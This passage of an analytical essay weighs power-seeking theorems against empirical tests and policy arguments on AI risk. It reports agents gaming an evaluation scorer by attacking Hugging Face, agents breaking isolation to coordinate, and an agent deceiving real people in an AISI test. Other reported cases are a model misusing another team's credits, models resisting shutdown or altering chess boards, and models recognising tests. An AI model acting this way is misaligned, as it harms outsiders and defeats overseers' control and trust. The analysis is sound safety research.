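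Blocking the official route caused the biggest increase. Of the 83 cases the researchers could confirm as attempts to get the job done, 74 began with the official procedure. In one blocked job, a model called GLM-5.1 covered a shortfall with another team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the rules reduced shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4 in 18.

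Another way to look for the mechanism is to follow one model through training. If optimising for results generally made systems seek power, we might expect them to reason more often about evading shutdown or copying themselves as training continues. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) gave the same 76 scenarios to successive versions of a small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, and used a second model to judge whether the answers contained such reasoning. The rate was 25% after training on example answers, peaked at 46% early in reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and fell to 12% by the end.

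This is evidence against a steady rise, though only for one small model. At the peak, two judging models agreed on only 55% of the answers, little better than chance, so the early increase may not mean much. The later fall doesn't show what happens when developers train agents on long projects, because problems with quick, checkable answers offer little reward for keeping options open.

### The incidents of 2026

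In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, two staff members of METR, an independent research group that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so that they could pass. Many of those looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks by mistake.

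The attack supports the informal argument because these agents broke into other machines to do better at a task, much as Omohundro expected of his chess robot. It offers little support for a claim about most goals, because all of these agents had much the same goal of getting a pass from the same scorer.

METR also found that some of the agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the group. Agents that cared only about their own scores might have done this if they expected to benefit from the results, but these agents may instead have adopted the group's aims. METR relied heavily on AI tools that it calls "often-unreliable" to analyse the transcripts, so its account of motives is provisional.

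The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered a smaller case in its own tests that month. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, which tried to deceive real people outside the test. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that several cases came close to causing it.

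AISI attributes the actions to the agents' attempts to solve the challenge. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse, and given no specific instruction against manipulating people. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task. Agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real.

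In these cases, the official route fails or seems bound to fail. In *Instrumental Choices*, blocking that route raised the rate of shortcuts from 2% to 18%. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a test, presented as a measure of power-seeking, in which models playing a strong chess program occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially after being told that they couldn't win by normal play. Altering the board wins a game but gives the model no lasting power. These results suggest a narrower cause than the usefulness of power for most goals: developers train systems to succeed at tasks, and some systems break rules when the permitted methods fail. The late version of o3, which usually broke its promise to finish a task, also fits this pattern.

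The theorems are already proved, so the incidents could at most show that real systems meet the theorems' conditions. The 2021 theorem concerns optimal policies for many goals, but the investigators saw agents that were far from optimal pursuing one kind of goal. We can't infer from the attack on Hugging Face what most goals favour, because an agent with a strong habit of passing tests might have attacked even if hardly any other goal would have favoured doing so.

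The attack is still a good reason to worry, because Hugging Face had the same problem whichever explanation is correct. The two incidents support a weaker form of Carlsmith's fourth premise, that deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with high impact. These agents were in tests rather than in public use, and the damage was far less than the trillion dollars he mentions. But they did try to gain access to other people's systems and win their trust without authorisation, and predicting that this would be dangerous did not require assuming an optimal policy.

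### What quiet behaviour shows

AI systems usually do their work and stop. In the replayed developer sessions in *ShutdownMod*, four of the seven models never failed to comply, over 3,000 tests each. When the shortcut in *Instrumental Choices* was useful but forbidden, models avoided it in 206 of 210 runs. Outside testing, AISI found no clear sign of activity like that in its incident.

This is evidence against reading the theorems as a forecast that today's systems will grab power whenever they have a goal. It also suggests that training to follow instructions usually outweighs any attraction such shortcuts have.

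It is much weaker evidence about what agents would do with more ambitious goals and better opportunities. An agent whose task takes ten minutes gains nothing from staying on for a year. By Tarsney's reasoning, an agent that already expects to get nearly everything it wants should try for absolute power only if it is almost certain to succeed, and few systems today are that likely to succeed. So even someone who believes in instrumental convergence would expect an agent with a small task and little chance of gaining power to behave quietly.

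Tests of this size can also miss rare behaviour. Even if the tests were independent, a model with no failures in 3,000 of them could still fail about once in every thousand shutdown requests, or 1,000 times in a million. The true rate could be higher, because the tests came from only 50 recorded sessions. People may also miss misconduct when it occurs. AISI's security team noticed its incident through general monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation as it ran.

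An agent's restraint would be more informative if the agent were working on a long project, had a realistic chance to take control of a valuable resource that would help, and had no instructions to leave that resource alone.

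## How much weight should a theorem carry beside empirical evidence?

Nobody has observed an agent with that much to gain, so anyone judging the risk has to combine proofs about idealised agents with tests of weaker ones. A proof shows that its conclusion follows from its assumptions, and no experiment can overturn that. But the conclusion applies to a real system only if the assumptions hold there, and the proof can't show whether they do.

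Take Krakovna and Kramar's theorem. An agent that meets their assumptions and has 99 lasting alternatives to shutdown will avoid shutdown with a probability of 99%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that we would put the chance at 20% for an agent that doesn't meet them. If p is the probability that the assumptions hold, our overall estimate should be

p × 99% + (1 − p) × 20%

| Probability that the assumptions hold | Overall chance that the agent avoids shutdown |
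|---|---|
| 1% | 21% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 91% |

The proof supplies only the 99%. Nobody draws an AI's goals at random, so p is the chance that the proof's assumptions are close enough to the truth for 99% to be about right. To learn about p, we have to study how training works. Before reading the proof, a careful person might have guessed 70% instead of 99%. If p is 10%, correcting that guess raises the overall estimate from 25% to 28%. Evidence that raised p from 10% to 50% would raise the estimate much further, to 60%.

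### One premise in Carlsmith's estimate

The table shows how much the theorems could affect Carlsmith's total estimate of about 5%. He gave 65% to his fourth premise, that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways. The table varies that figure and keeps the other five fixed.

| Probability of the power-seeking premise | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 35% | 2.8% |
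| 65% (Carlsmith's figure) | 5.1% |
| 80% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 7.9% |

A flawless proof of this premise would add less than three percentage points to the total, because the other five premises would still be uncertain. Losing confidence in the premise could lower the total by more than that. A reader who had relied entirely on the theorems and cut the premise to 10% after reading their critics would end up with a total below 1%. Carlsmith has no reason to make that cut, since he based the premise on the informal argument.

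Holding the other figures fixed is a simplification. Someone who became certain that AI systems would seek power might also think it more likely that the problem would grow into the disempowerment of humanity, the fifth premise. Raising that premise's probability from 40% to 80%, while treating the fourth as certain, gives an overall probability of 16%. But the theorems support the fifth premise even less than the fourth, because they don't model people at all.

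Some critics deny that such figures mean anything. In *AI Snake Oil*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that we have no past data to calibrate them against. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes the pair as part of a growing movement that wants firmer evidence before governments act. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check Carlsmith's 65% against a record of earlier superintelligent machines. The table is still useful because it shows how strongly the total depends on one premise, and readers who prefer other figures can redo the calculation with those.

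### Proofs and tests under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule lets us compare a proof with an experiment. We start with the odds that a claim is true and multiply them by the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that ordinary training will produce AI systems that seek dangerous amounts of power, and we start by giving it a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. The percentages below are invented.

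| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem about ideal agents | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| A system resists shutdown, in a test that rules out innocent explanations | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| A system resists shutdown after unclear instructions | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |
| A system behaves well in a test that it recognises as a test | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 19% |

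The theorem is true whether or not trained AI is dangerous, so it doesn't change the estimate. The well-designed test changes it a lot because the probability of each result depends on whether trained AI is dangerous. If the system had complied, the ratio would have been 40/85 and the estimate would have fallen instead, to about 11%.

The last two rows show that a result doesn't deserve weight just because it comes from an experiment. In the maths quiz where models blocked their own shutdown, muddled instructions could have produced the same behaviour in a harmless system. Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret, because models can behave differently in tests and in ordinary use, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release about the latest report by Bengio's team. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report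 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, which summarises the same report, adds that evaluations before release don't always predict what happens afterwards. If a dangerous system would pass a test almost as often as a safe one, a pass is nearly as weak as evidence as the theorem is.

However, the first row assumes a reasoner who already knows every mathematical truth, and nobody does. In 2019 a sensible person might have been unsure whether the informal argument for power-seeking was coherent. Suppose she gave it a 70% chance of being coherent, and put the danger at 30% if it was and 5% if it wasn't. Her overall estimate would have been 22.5%. A proof that the argument was coherent would have raised it to 30%, so it can be reasonable to become more worried after reading a theorem. But if she later finds OpenAI or Bengio's team citing the same theorem, she shouldn't raise her estimate again,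 because she has learned nothing new about AI.

### What a proof can do without data

A theorem carries full weight against a claim that something is impossible. If the sceptics' charge of projection means that power-seeking can't arise without human instincts, a single counterexample, such as the candy game, refutes it. This refutation doesn't depend on any facts about real AI systems. A sceptic can instead claim that real systems won't behave this way, but experiments have to settle that.

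Proofs also expose conditions that an argument in prose can leave out. The critic who warned Turner in 2021 against using his paper for outreach also argued that anyone can rewrite an environment so that each state includes a log of every past action. The agent faces the same choices, but its possible futures now form a tree whose branches never rejoin. If each state's reward is then drawn independently from the same distribution, every state has equal POWER. Turner agreed that the best policies have no particular tendency in a model that contains only exchanged text, but replied that POWER would change if the model also included resources an AI could gain in the outside world. Both points are correct, so anyone applying the theorem to a chatbot first has to decide what the chatbot's goals are about, a choice that few people who rely on the informal argument notice they have made.

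A theorem can also suggest experiments. Krakovna and Kramar's result implies that the share of agents that avoid shutdown should rise with the number of lasting alternatives, from at least half with one alternative to at least 90% with nine. Researchers could check this by giving many small agents an unfamiliar off switch and varying the number of alternatives. If the share stayed flat, the assumption of a random draw would be wrong for those agents. If it rose as predicted, the assumption would deserve more credit than critics give it. Such tests suit simple environments best. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* points out that in other environments, an agent's options often can't be ranked by power.

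### A bound that misled and a prediction that helped

Machine learning offers a warning about true theorems. A standard result limits how much worse a trained system can do on new examples than on its training examples. If the system can represent H different rules and sees n training examples, then, leaving out a small allowance for bad luck, the gap between the two error rates is at most about

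√(ln H / 2n)

A network with a million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, so ln H is about 22 million. With the 992 addition problems from Belrose and Pope's example, the formula allows a gap of up to 106. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Networks trained on those 992 problems do learn to add, even though bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take about 1.1 billion training examples, eleven times the number of four-digit addition problems.

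The bound is correct, but it fits the old expectation that very large models would fail on new examples. Belrose and Pope illustrate that expectation with *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning*, a popular textbook from 2006, in which a flexible curve passes through every data point and swings wildly in between. The example is right about the curve, but it was a mistake to treat the lack of a guarantee as a prediction of failure and apply that prediction to neural networks, whose training favours some rules over others. It is easy to make a similar mistake with the power-seeking theorems. The bound doesn't distinguish rules that training finds easily from rules it almost never finds, and a count over an orbit doesn't distinguish goals in this way either.

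Casper and colleagues quote *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, on damage to the ozone layer. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction motivated people to check. The prediction came from chemistry, not a theorem, but as with a theorem about future AI, the people who took it seriously could not yet show that the harm was coming.

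The prediction helped because it was about something people could measure. So was the formula for overfitting, and once researchers had trained large networks on real data, they could see that its warning didn't apply. By this standard, the power-seeking theorems have been only moderately useful. They give a reason to test for resistance to shutdown, but Omohundro had already predicted such resistance in 2008, and most tests so far don't depend on anything the theorems add to his argument.

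### The case for acting before the evidence is in

Bengio's team describes an "evidence dilemma" in its 2026 report. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable, but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, especially unprecedented ones. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed in 1986. Those successes helped persuade engineers to disregard safety warnings. Yet they were weak evidence of safety, because even if one launch in ten were fatal, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time. The absence of an AI catastrophe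 so far is even weaker evidence, because until recently no system could have caused one.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence depends on what companies choose to publish. Their example is Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in February 2023 and which sometimes threatened its users. They write that Microsoft fixed the problems without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Outsiders who ask for evidence before they support regulation may be asking for something only the company has.

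They respond by distinguishing rules about what developers may do (substantive regulation) from rules about how they do it (process regulation). An ingredient ban is substantive, while a nutrition label is a process requirement. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which produce the missing information. They list fifteen aims for process regulation, including registration of advanced models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

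One of the fifteen requirements that Casper and colleagues looked for in seven jurisdictions is that developers document how they would shut down the systems they control. They found that in February 2025 no jurisdiction had a full requirement in force, though the European Union had a partial one and Brazil had proposed one. The case for this requirement doesn't depend on a theorem about shutdown, because a company should know how to turn off its own systems whether or not the theorem holds.

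This is a good argument for gathering information, though Casper and colleagues weaken it with a comparison to the tobacco industry. They print recent objections to AI regulation next to a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking and invite readers to guess which is which. The resemblance shows that calls for more evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that they are one here, and sometimes there really isn't enough evidence. The two camps are also closer than the comparison suggests. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, reserves its high standard for "highly committal policy", and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance may justify delaying substantive rules.

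Indefinitely many risks lack precedents, so a government can't use the lack of a precedent to choose which ones to prepare for. It needs some account of how the disaster would come about, and a theorem can help a little by showing that at least one step in the account is consistent.

### The case for observation

When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, he said that the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Their objection concerned the harm itself, so a proof about what most goals favour would hardly have answered it.

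Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more detailed case against theoretical arguments in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026). In the pessimists' argument, as he describes it, an AI trained on a great variety of tasks learns that gaining power helps with nearly all of them. It then generalises this lesson to the real world, which it treats as just another task. He objects that pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof", and that the argument rests on many hidden assumptions.

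That charge doesn't fit the theorems well, because Turner and colleagues wrote their assumptions down. Amodei's other objection applies fully. He argues that it is very hard to predict an AI's behaviour from first principles, especially how it will generalise over millions of environments, and that people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out to be wrong. He rejects, for example, the assumption that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal. In his view, models learn a wide range of humanlike personas from their training text, and later training selects among these more than it installs a new goal.

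He gives an example that nobody would have derived from a theorem about optimal policies. Anthropic told Claude not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, seemed to conclude that it was a bad person, and then began to misbehave in other ways. Anthropic solved this by telling Claude that it was welcome to cheat because cheating would help the researchers understand the environments.

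Amodei denies that catastrophe is inevitable or even probable from first principles, but he thinks a combination of intelligence, agency, coherence and poor control is plausible and could threaten humanity's existence. For example, an AI might imitate the rebellious machines of science fiction, or decide that people deserve extermination for eating animals. He also expects hidden flaws in training to matter most once systems become more powerful than people, because they would then have far more options. This is a theoretical argument about options, fairly close to the reasoning he criticises.

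*On the Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's essay, describes his account of some opposing positions as close to a strawman. That seems fair where he presents the power-seeking argument as a claim that AI will inevitably destroy humanity, since Carlsmith put the risk at about 5% in his version of the argument.

In a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter defended the theory more directly. He wrote that instrumental convergence and the optimality of power-seeking are facts about the world that have proved useful in economics, biology and computer security. He argued that if they predict little about present AI systems, that is because those systems aren't yet very powerful, so their behaviour can't refute a claim about powerful agents. He added that an AI that never developed such tendencies wouldn't be powerful enough to do what people want, and that even if somebody built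 a capable AI without them, somebody else could build a more powerful one that sought power.

Another commenter answered with the example of an AI that writes software. It might understand that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program and still only write the program, because training had shaped it to write code, not to maximise the chance that the code gets written. He accepted that an AI that did seek power might be more powerful, but said the risk of somebody recklessly building one was a different argument. He was right, because that risk depends on what competing developers do, which the power-seeking theorems don't cover.

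If today's systems are too weak for their good behaviour to count against the theory, as the first commenter argues, then their blackmail and sabotage can't count for much in its favour either. He could reasonably reply that early misbehaviour is more surprising than early restraint, but he should then say how capable a system would have to be before its good behaviour counted against the theory. His description of current systems as not very dangerous also looks less accurate now, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after Amodei's essay appeared.

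A third participant, who believes that power-seeking patterns tend to win out over time, conceded that Amodei was "not unreasonable" to want a proof. He thought Turner's theorems came closest but didn't prove quite what was needed. A fourth suggested that whether power-seeking wins out depends on how long and uncertain the path is from an action to its result. Long paths would favour planning and power-seeking, while short ones would favour imitation. This idea is more useful than further argument about whether the theory is true, because researchers can test it by varying the length of the path.

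Empirical evidence has weak points too, as another commenter noted. Amodei dismisses complaints that tests like the blackmail scenario are artificial, arguing that similar traps may exist in real training. But he warns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise tests, which makes its good behaviour in them less reassuring. The commenter pointed out that the blackmail scenario was one of those tests, and that Anthropic had originally presented it as a way to find dangers in deployment, not in training. If it matters that the model found the scenario fake, it is hard to dismiss critics who called it fake.

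### How strong an argument does a policy need?

Politicians have also questioned the quality of the research. Turner's 2024 essay against counting arguments quoted a letter in which members of the US House of Representatives worried about how NIST, the national standards agency, would cope with the state of AI safety research. They described the research findings as "often self-referential" and lacking criticism from outside experts. The complaint about outside criticism doesn't strictly apply to the power-seeking theorems, because reviewers for a leading conference accepted both the 2021 and the 2022 paper. But reviewers can confirm that a proof is correct without asking whether it justifies legislation, and much of the debate about whether it does took place on internet forums.

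Thorstad wants the strength of the argument to match the policy interest in it. He draws a lesson from the theorems that he calls "nothing from nothing", which is that an argument that assumes very little about what AI systems want can't show that they will seek power in a harmful way. To reach that conclusion, its defenders have to add assumptions about how the systems are built, how they learn and what they learn from. A theorem with weak assumptions applies widely but has a weak conclusion, and stronger assumptions need evidence.

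He also points out that money and attention given to AI risk could go to other causes. Philosophers who give priority to the long-term future often name AI as the leading threat to it. If the case for that threat is weaker than they think, poverty, global health and climate change become relatively more attractive.

Thorstad is right that a more alarming threat calls for a stronger argument, but the strength needed also depends on what the policy costs. Suppose an accident would do a trillion dollars of damage, roughly Carlsmith's threshold for high impact. A rule requiring developers to document shutdown procedures, at a cost of $100 million, pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the accident by a hundredth of a percentage point. A delay that costs the economy $100 billion has to lower it by ten percentage points. A plausible mechanism and a few worrying tests might justify the rule,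 but they fall far short of justifying the delay, which would need good evidence both that the accident is likely and that waiting would prevent it.

This arithmetic can be abused, because almost any imagined disaster will justify some expense if we assume it is large enough. Turner, who opposes laws that treat scheming AI as a probable outcome, avoids the problem by holding back countermeasures until someone observes an AI seeking power on its own initiative. This rule costs little until that happens, but it works only if people notice the behaviour in time. When AISI's agents began deceiving strangers during an evaluation in July 2026, nobody at the institute was watching the evaluation as it ran.
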